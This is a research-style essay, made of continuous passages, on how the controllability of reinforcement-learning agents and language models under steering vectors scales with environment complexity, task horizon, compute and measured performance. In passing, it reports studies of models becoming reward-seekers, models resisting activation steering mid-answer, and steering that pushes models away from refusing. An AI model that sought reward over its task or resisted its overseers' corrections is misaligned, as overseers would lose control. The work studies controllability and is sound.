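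Real models don't always become reward-seekers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the open model Olmo 3 to repeat an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. vigji taught snapshots from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader wants one thing and some other authority wants another, then measured which they tried to please. Olmo 3 did not show the effect found in the original experiment. The repeat changed the amount of reinforcement learning but not its variety, so it doesn't test the hypothesis about variety.

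If the hypothesis is right, more varied training could make a policy easier to steer but make steering vectors harder to combine in that same policy, so an experiment would have to measure both. A single strategy that drives behaviour in many environments might give a steering vector one effective target. But two vectors meant for different tasks might then act on the same internal feature and interfere more.

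### Measuring complexity without a common unit

The main objection to this axis is that complexity has no common unit. One network can have twice as many parameters as another, but it's unclear what it would mean for Craftax to be twice as complex as StarPilot. Without a unit, a researcher can't fit a slope or predict what happens at ten times the complexity.

Within one family of environments, a simple count may be enough to measure complexity. Zheng and colleagues cite Jones (2021), who found that the law relating playing strength to compute in board games changes predictably with board size. Enlarging a board from 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 squares is easy to specify, but games on larger boards also tend to last longer, so this count can mix complexity with task horizon.

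Compute could provide a common unit for comparing environments from different families. A researcher could define an environment's complexity as the least compute with which a reference set of networks reaches some fraction of the maximum score. The ranking of environments would depend on the fraction chosen. Suppose one game takes 10¹⁵ FLOPs to reach 90% and 10¹⁸ to reach 99%, while another takes 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷. The first game is simpler at 90% but more complex at 99%.

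Another possibility is to measure the complexity of the learned policy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the *local learning coefficient*, which roughly reflects how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its performance. In a gridworld, training went through stages in which regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) fell sharply while the coefficient rose. The paper uses the coefficient to explain training, not to rank environments. It would be a poor axis for ranking them because it rises during training even when the environment stays the same, so a trend plotted against it would mix the effects of environment complexity and training compute.

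The most practical answer is to change one property of an environment and treat the two versions as separate conditions. The locked-door version of Craftax would keep the map, observations and network the same, but the agent could no longer skip fighting on its way to the dungeon. If steering or composition then differed between the versions, this would show that the reward structure matters, without requiring a unit of complexity.

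A policy trained with the locked door might learn more slowly, so it could be less competent than the other policy after the same amount of compute. Researchers could therefore compare the two policies both at equal compute and at equal success. Both policies should also face the same test levels, because otherwise a difference in test difficulty could look like an effect of training.

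## The case for task horizon

A task can get longer without new rules, objects or skills. For example, an agent can walk down a longer corridor or make the same correction in more files. Unlike environment complexity, length also has a natural unit, the step.

Long tasks are also where people most need control. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent that works for hours may change files or send messages before anyone looks. Yet Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely in single-turn chat, although developers increasingly deploy the same models as agents that use tools over many turns.

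### Four kinds of horizon

| Kind | What it counts | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount horizon | Future steps that carry weight in training | The discount rate γ |
| Episode length | Steps until an attempt ends | The environment and the policy |
| Number of decisions | Actions, or tokens of reasoning | The policy and the definition of a step |
| Human time | Minutes or hours a person would need | The people who serve as the reference |

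The length of a task can depend heavily on whether it is measured in human working time, tokens or tool calls. Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug that would take an engineer two hours, using 30,000 tokens of reasoning and 40 tool calls. Another agent might fix the same bug with 60,000 tokens and 20 tool calls. A researcher who counts tool calls and one who counts tokens would then disagree about which agent had the longer task.

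The discount horizon can be long even when nothing in the task depends on the distant future. In the digit-labelling environment described earlier, Hilton and colleagues set it as high as 256 steps.

Episode length is partly an outcome of the test. A vector that makes a maze agent wander also lengthens its episodes, so a plot of control against episode length would partly plot control against itself. The shortest distance to the target is a better choice because the researcher can set it before the test.

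Measuring tasks by how long they take a person makes it possible to compare agents that take steps of different sizes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure to estimate the length of software task that a model completes in half of its attempts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) cites METR's 2025 finding that this length was doubling every seven months. But a task can take a person two hours because it has many easy parts or one very hard part, and the two kinds of task test control differently.

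How much errors accumulate depends on the number of points where control can fail. This number is usually closer to the number of consequential decisions than to the number of tokens, even though a steering vector typically acts on every token.

### How small errors accumulate

If steps are independent and a single slip means failure, as in the earlier maze example, an intervention that holds with probability p at each step succeeds over t steps with probability pᵗ.

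| Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.98 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.0023 | 21 |

Suppose two policies of different sizes differ by one percentage point per step in both a ten-step test and a 300-step test. Size would appear to hardly matter in the shorter test but to matter a great deal in the longer one.

Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to give the task length H at which the success rate falls to s:

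H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, H is about 34 steps at p = 0.98, 69 at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, halving the rate of slips roughly doubles the length of task over which control holds.

The same table also applies to composition. If two vectors each hold with probability 0.99 per step and fail independently, both hold with probability 0.98 per step. Over 100 steps, each vector alone succeeds 37% of the time and the pair succeeds 13% of the time. A researcher should compare the pair's success rate with the product of the separate success rates. Otherwise, composition will seem to get worse as tasks get longer, even when the vectors don't interfere with each other.

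If steps were independent, studies would not need a horizon axis, because a researcher could measure p on short tasks and calculate the results for longer ones. Long tests are informative because real agents violate the assumptions behind that calculation and can do better or worse than it predicts.

### Recovery and repeated mistakes

Errors can accumulate much less when the agent is able to recover from them. Suppose the agent leaves the intended course with probability 0.01 at each step and, when off course, returns with probability 0.2 per step. In the long run it is on course 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or 95%, of the time. If the probability of leaving rises to 0.02, it is on course 91% of the time. The 21-fold gap at 300 steps shrinks to four percentage points, provided that only the agent's final position matters. If one wrong step deletes a file that nobody can restore, the original calculation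 still applies.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigns numbers to words. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the plan, so a longer task needed no new skill. Five of the seven models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, almost always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of them had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts.

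To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone lowered it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns but were just as prone to this second effect. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the second effect.

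A steered language model also reads its own earlier text. If a steering vector fails for a few turns, the transcript contains examples of the unsteered behaviour, which might encourage more of it. Sinha and colleagues measured competence, not steering, but their method would transfer easily. A researcher could fill the history with a chosen share of steered and unsteered turns and measure the vector's effect on the next turn.

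There is some direct evidence that steering wears off. Pinto cites Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that steering a model towards a persona weakens over a dialogue. They traced the decline to stored activations from earlier turns, which the model reuses to save computation. A decline with this cause may be simple to fix, for example by recomputing the activations at each turn.

Self-correction can also counteract steering, because the policy may correct the steered behaviour as if it were an error. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that models sometimes recover mid-answer from steering that pulls them off task, even while the steering remains active. This happened in 3.8% of cases for Llama-3.3-70B and in less than 1% for smaller models. Those rates are low, but a long task gives a model many more opportunities to recover.

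### Training horizon and the amount of experience

So far the horizon has varied only at test time. Training with a longer discount horizon usually takes more experience.

In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the algorithm makes each action more or less likely according to the discounted rewards that followed it. Hilton and colleagues worked out what this does when timesteps are independent, as in the digit environment. The label that the policy gives to the current digit affects only the current reward, r₀. The later rewards, γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, depend on other digits, so they add noise to the score that the algorithm gives this action. The variance of that noise is

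(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) Var(r) = γ²/(1 − γ²) · Var(r)

Hilton and colleagues' horizon length h, defined by γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), makes γ equal to (h − 1)/(h + 1), so γ² = (h − 1)²/(h + 1)² and 1 − γ² = 4h/(h + 1)². Dividing one by the other gives

γ²/(1 − γ²) = (h − 1)²/4h = ¼(h + 1/h − 2)

The variance of the gradient is therefore approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the part of the variance inherent in the task, and Π is the strength of the noise from misplaced credit. Neither depends on h. At h = 1, the algorithm credits each action only with its own reward, so the noise term vanishes. When h is large, 1/h is negligible and the variance grows linearly with h.

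Averaging over twice as many samples halves the variance, so the experience needed to reach a given level of performance should also grow roughly linearly in h, from a fixed starting amount. Lengthening the horizon therefore greatly increases the required experience only once the part that grows with h dominates. If Σ is 20 times as large as Π, going from h = 1 to h = 16 raises the required experience by a factor of 1.7, going from 1 to 256 raises it by a factor of 13.7, and going from 256 to 512 raises it by a factor of 1.9.

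Hilton and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks of several sizes with h between 1 and 256 and recording how much experience each needed to label 99% of digits correctly. The results closely followed a straight line, though less so for short horizons and larger networks. At very short horizons, the required experience fell slightly as h rose, which they suspect was due to poorly tuned training settings.

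They also examined how the best network size grows with compute. A longer horizon mostly shifted the whole relationship towards higher compute, which changes the coefficient of the power law but not the exponent. According to their fitted equations, the compute budget at which 500,000 parameters is the best network size is about four times larger when h is 256 than when h is 1. The fitted exponent did fall, from 0.80 to 0.66, but they attribute this at least partly to under-training, because the larger networks had not reached the compute-efficient frontier at the longest horizons by the end of training.

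If the same pattern holds elsewhere, a policy with a longer training horizon needs more training to reach the same performance, but its performance scales in the same way. Policies trained with h = 10 and h = 200 on the same amount of experience may therefore be at different stages of learning, so a steering study should also compare them at equal performance, as with the two versions of Craftax.

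The derivation covers only one of the difficulties of long tasks. In a real maze, an early turn affects later rewards, so those rewards carry information about the turn as well as noise. The agent must also explore to find any reward. Hilton and colleagues note that independent timesteps remove the need for exploration, and they doubt that their fixed part is negligible in realistic tasks.

### A guarantee for combined policies

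Discounting also appears in a theoretical result about composition. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that already has several policies and, for each one, an estimate of the return that would follow each action. At every step the agent takes the action with the highest estimate under any of the policies. They call this *generalised policy improvement*. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, then for every state s and action a

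Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

Here Q is the true expected return of the combined policy after taking action a, and Qᵢ is that of policy i. The combined policy does at least as well as the best single policy if the estimates are perfect, but with imperfect estimates it could do worse by up to 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99. Roughly speaking, bad estimates can reduce the return by 2ε per step, and a constant loss at every step has a discounted total 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

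A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for a new task. It applies when the reward for every task is a weighted sum of the same features, such as +1 for a key and −1 for stepping in water. The shortfall is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ·d + ε)

where d is the distance between the new task's weights and those of the most similar task the agent has already solved, and φₘₐₓ is the length of the largest feature vector. A follow-up paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extends the guarantees to rewards that don't have this form.

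The bound gives the largest possible loss, so its tenfold increase when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 does not mean that composition gets ten times worse. The actual loss may be zero. If every estimate is too high by exactly ε, for instance, the agent ranks the actions correctly and loses nothing, but the bound is unchanged.

The bound also depends on how estimation errors grow. With rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible return is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If ε is 0.05 in both cases, the bounds are 1 and 10, each 10% of the highest return. If ε grows in proportion to the return, from 0.05 to 0.5, the bounds are 1 and 100, and the second guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't determine which of these happens in practice.

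The penalty is also not specific to composition. Barreto and colleagues point out that it is identical for a single policy with the same errors, so the factor gives no reason to expect long horizons to degrade two combined skills more than one skill alone. The guarantee also compares the combined policy with the best single policy, so an agent that fetched the key and ignored the water could satisfy it. It covers policies combined through value estimates, and extending it to steering vectors would need a separate argument.

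### Steering moved from chat to agents

Pinto tested directly whether steering that works in chat still works in an agent. The models received the same requests either as ordinary chat or in the ReAct format, in which a model writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result before continuing. A vector built from chat data pushed the models away from refusing. Pinto divided the change in refusal rate in the agent by the change in chat, so a ratio above 1 means steering was stronger in the agent.

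Across six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the ratio ranged from 0.43 for Yi-1.5-9B to 2.00 for Gemma-2-9B. For three of the six, the 95% interval included 1. Pinto checked the vector's trace in the activations in three models and found it was between 83% and 116% as large in the agent as in chat. Measuring only activations would therefore have missed the change in behaviour.

A later version of the study shows that the ratio was a poor summary. In all five cases Pinto could score, the agent setting amplified steering at one strength and weakened it at another. Whether a model counts as an "amplifier" or an "attenuator" therefore depends on the strength the researcher chose.

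A difference in starting points is enough to cause this. In the first version, Qwen2.5-7B refused 72% of requests in chat and 61% in the agent before any steering. Suppose a moderate push lowers these rates to 52% and 31%. The effects are 20 and 30 points, a ratio of 1.5. A stronger push that lowers both rates to zero would have effects of 72 and 61 points, a ratio of 0.85.

The later version instead measures the horizontal shift between the two dose–response curves. A fit that included this shift matched the data better than the alternative in all five cases. When Pinto removed the highest strengths, which may push the model beyond its normal operating range, that advantage was no longer clear in two of the five. The shift is a better summary than the ratio, but it may not describe every model.

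Length does not seem to explain the change between chat and agent. In the first version, Pinto added the parts of the agent setup one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B. The ReAct format alone produced the whole increase in the ratio, and the loop of tool calls and results added nothing measurable. Steering only before the first tool result reproduced 88% of the increase, while steering only afterwards reproduced none of it. However, the episodes were short, the tool always returned the same value, and a model can decide whether to refuse almost immediately. The study is good evidence that a steering setting measured in chat needs recalibration in an agent, but it does not show what happens over hundreds of steps.

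Steering vectors built from an agent's own activity can work well. Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter model along five behavioural traits in 1,800 agent runs. The autonomy vector shifted behaviour by about one standard deviation.

Tasks with many steps may also need different vectors at different times. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) steered agents through household chores, online shopping, science experiments and grid navigation. They compared one fixed vector, built from successful and failed attempts across the whole dataset, with a vector built for each task from similar past tasks. The table gives the average score over the four benchmarks.

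| Model | No steering | One fixed vector | Vector for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 18.6 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 16.8 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 22.8 | 36.3 |

The fixed vector lowered every model's average, but its effect varied widely. With Qwen3-8B, it raised success on household chores from 39.6% to 47.0% and cut the shopping score from 46.3 to 20.7. A second way of building a fixed vector changed the averages by about two points or less. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare short and long versions of the same task, so their results suggest only that a vector that helps on one task can hurt on another. If the stages of a single long job differ as much as these tasks do, a vector that stays on throughout could help in some stages and hurt in others.

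### Separating length from difficulty

One objection to using task horizon as the axis is that longer tasks are usually harder too. A two-hour programming job has more steps than a five-minute one, but it also needs more knowledge and better planning. As the previous section described, models follow instructions less well on harder problems, so control could decline as tasks get longer even if length itself had no effect.

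Steering can be tested in the same way as the running-total task, by lengthening the task without making any step harder. Suppose a vector produces the intended writing style in 98% of answers to single questions. If slips are independent, the style should last through a list of 30 similar questions in 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of attempts. If the measured figure is 30%, control gets worse as the list grows. If it is 80%, slips are probably concentrated in a few attempts. The researcher should shuffle the questions so that the later ones aren't harder by accident.

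This design can't remove every difference, because a longer list also gives the model more text to keep track of. Sinha and colleagues could separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of earlier mistakes only by editing the history. The distinction may not matter for a practical forecast, since real long tasks come with long histories. It does matter for fixing the problem, because shortening the history and correcting its errors are different remedies.

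A maze designer can lengthen the corridors without changing the junctions, or add junctions without changing the total distance. Longer corridors give the agent more steps but no new choices of route. If steering fails mainly at junctions, as the maze network's split between cheese and corner would suggest, only the added junctions should reduce success. Mini and colleagues' per-step score fell in larger mazes, but those mazes would typically have had both longer routes and more junctions, so that result can't separate their effects.

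## The case for measured performance

Much of the worry about control concerns what future systems will be able to do. A policy that can break into a computer network is dangerous whether it is a large model trained briefly or a small one trained for a long time. A study motivated by that worry should compare policies by what they can do and test whether the more capable ones are harder to steer.

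A performance axis may also stay valid as training methods improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) treats better algorithms as a multiplier on compute, so the same number of FLOPs produces a more capable model each year. A steering trend plotted against FLOPs would then go out of date. Outsiders can also measure performance even if a developer keeps a model's size and training compute secret.

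*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that language models with the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, get similar scores on other tasks even if they differ in size or amount of training data. The paper did not measure steering, but steering might follow the same pattern.

Competence can also explain an apparent size effect. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked on every instruction-tuned model with at least 4 billion parameters but unevenly on smaller ones. The smallest, Gemma 3 270M, chose the right tool only about one time in 15, the rate for random guessing, and the paper reports no effective steering for it. A simpler explanation than resistance to steering is that this model can't do the task, so it has no real choice of tool to redirect.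 A plot against size would still make it look resistant.

### Why raw return is a poor scale

Mean return is the obvious measure of performance, but equal gains in return can require different gains in skill. In StarPilot, the later points need little extra skill, probably because of how the game gives rewards. An agent earns 1 for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level, so once it can survive that long, it collects the bonus and has more time to destroy enemies.

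This unevenness distorts any trend plotted against return. Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute lowers a steering success rate by 10 percentage points. The first increase raises the return from 5 to 10, and the second raises it from 10 to 20. The success rate then falls by 2 points per unit of return at first and by 1 point later, so the loss of control seems to slow. Rescaling the return keeps the policies in the same order, so a steady decline remains a decline, but it changes the slope and any forecast made by extending the line.

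### Intrinsic performance and its power law

Hilton and colleagues avoid the problem with intrinsic performance, I, the least compute needed to reach a policy's return, across all network sizes. If reaching a return of 15 takes at least 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a policy that reached it with 10¹⁷ FLOPs still has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁶.

After an initial period of training, intrinsic performance approximately follows the law used earlier to compare the Procgen difficulty modes:

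I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

The left side shrinks as the policy improves, so it behaves like an error. The first term on the right is the error due to limited network size N, and the second is the error due to limited experience E. With unlimited experience the second term vanishes, and only a larger network can improve the policy further. The exponents α_N and α_E determine how quickly the terms shrink as N and E grow. At α_N = 0.453, for instance, doubling the network size cuts the first term by 27%. The constants N_c and E_c set the scale of each term.

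The definition of intrinsic performance determines the exponent β. Intrinsic performance equals compute on the compute-efficient frontier, which requires 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E.

The law also gives the best network size for a compute budget C. In units where C = N × E, the experience is E = C/N, so

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c·N/C)^(α_E)

A larger network reduces the first term, but it leaves less compute for experience and so increases the second. The best size minimises the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying by N, gives

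α_N·(N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E·(E_c·N/C)^(α_E)

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives N^(α_N + α_E) ∝ C^(α_E), and therefore

N ∝ C^(α_E/(α_N + α_E)) = C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E))

If the two exponents are equal, the best network size and the best amount of experience both grow as the square root of compute. In StarPilot's hard mode, α_N is 0.453 and α_E is 0.533, so the best size grows as C^0.54. With ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.5 times larger and train for about 2.9 times as many steps.

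| Environment | Exponent for best size | Growth in best size per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | about 0.40 to 0.65 | 2.5 to 4.5 times |
| Digit labelling | 0.66 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 6.3 times |
| Dota 2, a battle game, one against one | about 0.76 | 5.8 times |

Hilton and colleagues warn against conclusions that depend on the exact values. Besides the under-trained networks and single-run snapshots mentioned earlier, their learning curves were noisy. Researchers first measured the corresponding exponent for language models at about 0.73, and more careful work later put it at about 0.50. Zheng and colleagues, who did train separate runs for each budget, found 0.44 in StarPilot, compared with Hilton and colleagues' 0.65 in easy mode and 0.54 in hard mode. (They also used a different training algorithm and measured size in arithmetic per frame, so measurement error may not explain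 the whole gap.)

In StarPilot's hard mode, the fitted law implies that a network with 1.24 million parameters reaches an intrinsic performance of 3 × 10¹³ (in parameters times steps) after about 40 million steps. A network a quarter of that size reaches it after about 97 million steps and uses about 40% less compute. Comparing these two policies at equal performance therefore means comparing a large network with a smaller one that has had more than twice the experience.

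### Elo ratings for agents that play alone

Elo ratings come from chess and express skill through win rates. A player rated D points above an opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 points.

Zheng and colleagues adapted the system to single-player games. They took the final agent from every training run, added a random policy, and scored all of them on the same 1,024 held-out instances of the environment. For every pair of agents, the one with the higher return on an instance won that instance, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They then fitted one rating per agent to the win rates and set the random policy's rating to zero.

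The best rating at each compute budget rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. The best agent at one budget should therefore beat the best agent at a tenth of that budget on about 80% of instances in StarPilot and 78% in Craftax.

Zheng and colleagues fitted these lines to budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs and tested them at 10 and 100 times the largest budget. The last column shows, in percentage points, how far from 50% the predicted agent's win rate against the actual agent would be.

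| Test | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Win-rate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.8 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.4 |
| StarPilot, 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.3 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.4 |

Both predictions at 10¹⁹ FLOPs were about 80 points too high, so the lines may be starting to bend. Network size could account for some of the shortfall. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, Zheng and colleagues compared several sizes and used the best rating, but at 10¹⁹ they had enough compute to test only the size that their fitted law recommended. Using the recommended size at 10¹⁸ would have lowered the rating by 8 points in StarPilot and 25 in Craftax.

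Mean return was much harder to predict. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the results at smaller budgets well but extrapolated poorly. In Craftax, it did not fit even the results at smaller budgets, and it missed by a wide margin at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. This comparison covers only straight lines, so a curve with a ceiling, like the sigmoid that fits language models' pass rates, might have predicted return better.

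The choice between ratings and win rates also affects which policies count as equal. Fogelson and colleagues point out that Elo is the logarithm of a strength score that can keep rising, at least in games without draws, while a win rate can't exceed 100%. A cheap smartphone and the best chess engine both beat any human, so their win rates against humans are nearly the same even though the engine is far stronger. Two agents that beat a reference opponent 99% and 99.9% of the time differ by 0.9 percentage points but by about 400 Elo points. Near 50%, the same difference in win rate corresponds to about 6 Elo points. A study that matches policies to within one percentage point could therefore pair policies of very unequal strength near the top of the scale.

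### Ratings and the league

A rating describes an agent only relative to the others in its league. Adding agents can change the existing ratings, because one number per agent can't reproduce every win rate exactly. This is manageable when agents play alone. The win rate between two agents then depends only on their returns, so adding others doesn't affect it. Researchers can also keep a fixed set of reference agents and rate each new agent against them.

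*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) notes that Elo can't represent loops like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C on one level, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. A beats B on two of the three levels, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Elo gives all three the same rating, although each does best on a different level. The loop would be visible in the table of win rates, so researchers should check that table before they match agents on their ratings.

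Elo also ignores the size of a win. An agent that scores 11 on 60% of levels and 0 on the rest gets a higher rating than one that always scores 10, despite a mean return of only 6.6. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ratings have no direct meaning in terms of the task. Their best Craftax agent has a rating of 2,186 and a benchmark score of 54.0%, and only the score indicates roughly how much of the game it has mastered. Mean return is therefore still worth reporting alongside Elo.

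### What matching on performance removes

Performance results from size and training, so holding it fixed can hide part of their effect. Suppose larger networks become more competent, and greater competence makes them harder to steer. Size would then seem to make no difference among equally competent policies. This would correctly answer whether size matters apart from competence, but it would mislead a developer who is about to train a larger model and expects it to be more competent.

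Matching can also create an effect that doesn't exist. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate this with a school that randomly assigns students to a civics class to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. Suppose researchers compare only students who have little interest in politics after the class. Those who took the class and are still uninterested were probably the hardest to engage. They may vote less than uninterested students who never took it, so the class seems to discourage voting even if it doesn't. Montgomery and colleagues show that the bias can be any size and go in either direction.

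The same thing can happen with training runs. Suppose small networks score 50 on average and large ones score 60, with some variation due to luck. Matching at a score of 55 pairs lucky small networks with unlucky large ones. If each point of luck also raises steering success by one percentage point, and size has no effect on steering, the small networks' success rate will still be 10 percentage points higher.

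Researchers can avoid this by training each network size until its average score over all runs reaches the target, then keeping every run, whether it scored above or below the target. This gives a fair comparison between two complete recipes for reaching the same average score. It doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller networks will have had more training.

### Equal scores and different policies

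Two policies can earn almost the same score while pursuing different goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was usually in one corner. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return by ignoring the cheese. With standard training, agents continued to favour the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. A vector that changes how strongly a policy pursues cheese could greatly affect an agent that seeks cheese but have little effect on one that seeks the corner.

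Even networks that behave identically can differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal taxi driver. They checked every situation that each network could reach in a five-job task and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically. But these networks differed in how much they relied on inputs such as fuel and position. When the researchers gave five of them seven jobs instead of five, their chances of finishing were 0%, 0%, 18%, 94% and 100%. The networks learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the study didn't test steering. But because steering acts on a network's internals, policies that match perfectly on a test could respond to it differently.

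Researchers can match agents more closely on a set of separate scores than on a single total. For the mazes, the set could include success with the cheese away from the corner. For Craftax, it could include separate scores for fighting and for entering the dungeon, since an agent can reach the same total with more of one skill and less of the other. No set of tests covers everything, though. Raj found that steering settings that stayed within the permitted loss on three general tests could still damage abilities outside them. Researchers should therefore steer several training runs at each score, because the spread between runs would show how much steering varies for reasons the score doesn't capture.

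### Performance beyond the observed range

Intrinsic performance can't predict returns that no policy has reached. If the best StarPilot agent so far scores 25, the data don't show how much compute a score of 30 would take. Within the range of returns already reached, the scaling law can still predict how untested combinations of network size and experience would perform. For example, Hilton and colleagues estimate that an infinitely wide StarPilot network would match the final score of their largest network in about half as many steps.

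Some games have a performance measure that scales smoothly by itself, which makes it possible to extrapolate further. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes roughly follows a power law. Halving that ratio takes about four to six times as much compute, depending on the difficulty mode. In Dota 2, the TrueSkill rating, which is similar to Elo, worked well except at the highest levels. Hilton and colleagues suspect that their networks were approaching a ceiling, but two plausible formulas put it at 35 and 54 points. If the ceiling is 35, no network in the family could reach a TrueSkill of 45, so a forecast of steering at that level would depend on which formula is right.

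### When to match on performance

Matching on performance is the right choice for someone who needs a certain level of ability and can get it in several ways. If a company needs a warehouse robot to succeed in 95% of attempts, and could use either a small network trained for a long time or a large one trained briefly, it would want to know which is easier to steer. Matching also suits safety rules that apply once a model passes a capability test, and studies that ask whether controllability changes with size only because competence does.

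Measured performance is the wrong scaling axis for predicting how the next tenfold increase in compute will affect control. If greater competence makes agents harder to steer, that is part of the effect the developer will face, and matching agents on performance would remove it.

Researchers should match policies on a score measured without steering, at a level well above chance. They should also compare how often each policy already shows the behaviour they want to change, because two policies with the same score can still differ in how close that rate is to 0% or 100%.

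## How a trend can change sign with the axis

Two studies can test the same policies and report opposite trends in controllability without either making a mistake. This can happen when the policies differ in more than one way, because each researcher must choose what to hold fixed as the quantity on the axis grows.

### Nine invented policies

In this invented example, a researcher trains nine policies, one for every combination of three network sizes and three amounts of experience, and gives each a controllability score out of 100. The score rises 4 points for every tenfold increase in parameter count (N) at fixed experience (E), and falls 3 points for every tenfold increase in E at fixed N.

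| | 10⁷ steps | 10⁸ steps | 10⁹ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ parameters | 50 | 47 | 44 |
| 10⁷ parameters | 54 | 51 | 48 |
| 10⁸ parameters | 58 | 55 | 52 |

For these policies, control improves with scale down a column but gets worse along a row, so readers can correctly draw opposite conclusions depending on which one they read.

Compute (C) is proportional to N × E, so the trend against compute depends on how the researcher divides extra compute between size and experience. If N grows as C^p, then E grows as C^(1−p), and the change in score per tenfold increase in compute is

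4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3

The slope is zero at p = 3/7, or about 0.43. The environment and the training method largely determine which p is most efficient. For the Procgen games, Hilton and colleagues found values from about 0.40 to 0.65. The slope is −0.2 at the lower end and +1.55 at the upper end. Two teams could therefore train efficiently on two games from the same benchmark and disagree about whether control improves with compute, even if size and experience affected control identically in both games.

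The negative slope is so small that a thousandfold increase in compute would produce a drop of only 0.6 points, which few studies could detect. Hilton and colleagues also mention a conjecture that careful measurement would give a p of about 0.5 in every domain, in which case the slope would be +0.5 everywhere. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in p can give a forecast the wrong sign.

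*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) reports that models' ability to follow constraints in their reasoning rises with size and falls with more reinforcement learning, the same signs as in the hypothetical example.

### Equal compute and equal performance

At fixed compute, a network ten times larger gets a tenth of the experience. In the example, its score rises 4 points because it is larger and another 3 because it trains on less experience, so the slope is +7 per tenfold increase in N. This slope appears along the table's diagonal from top right to bottom left, where the scores are 44, 51 and 58.

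The slopes at fixed experience and at fixed compute have the same sign here, but they can have opposite signs. Suppose instead that the score falls by 1 point per tenfold increase in network size N and by 3 points per tenfold increase in experience E. At fixed experience, larger networks are harder to control. At fixed compute, a network ten times larger trains on a tenth of the experience, so its score falls by 1 point because of its size and rises by 3 because of the reduced experience. The net gain of 2 points means that larger networks are easier to control at fixed compute.

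The sign can even depend on whether "compute" includes the simulator. Hilton and colleagues treat the environment as costing as much per step as a network with Nₑ parameters, which makes the total cost proportional to (N + Nₑ) × E. At fixed total cost, making the network 1% larger then reduces experience by about N/(N + Nₑ) percent. With the second set of invented effects, the slope per tenfold increase in N is

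−1 + 3N/(N + Nₑ)

This value is close to −1 when the simulator uses far more compute than the network and close to +2 when it uses far less. It changes sign where N is half of Nₑ. Two teams with the same policies could disagree about the trend's sign because only one of them counted the compute used to run the game.

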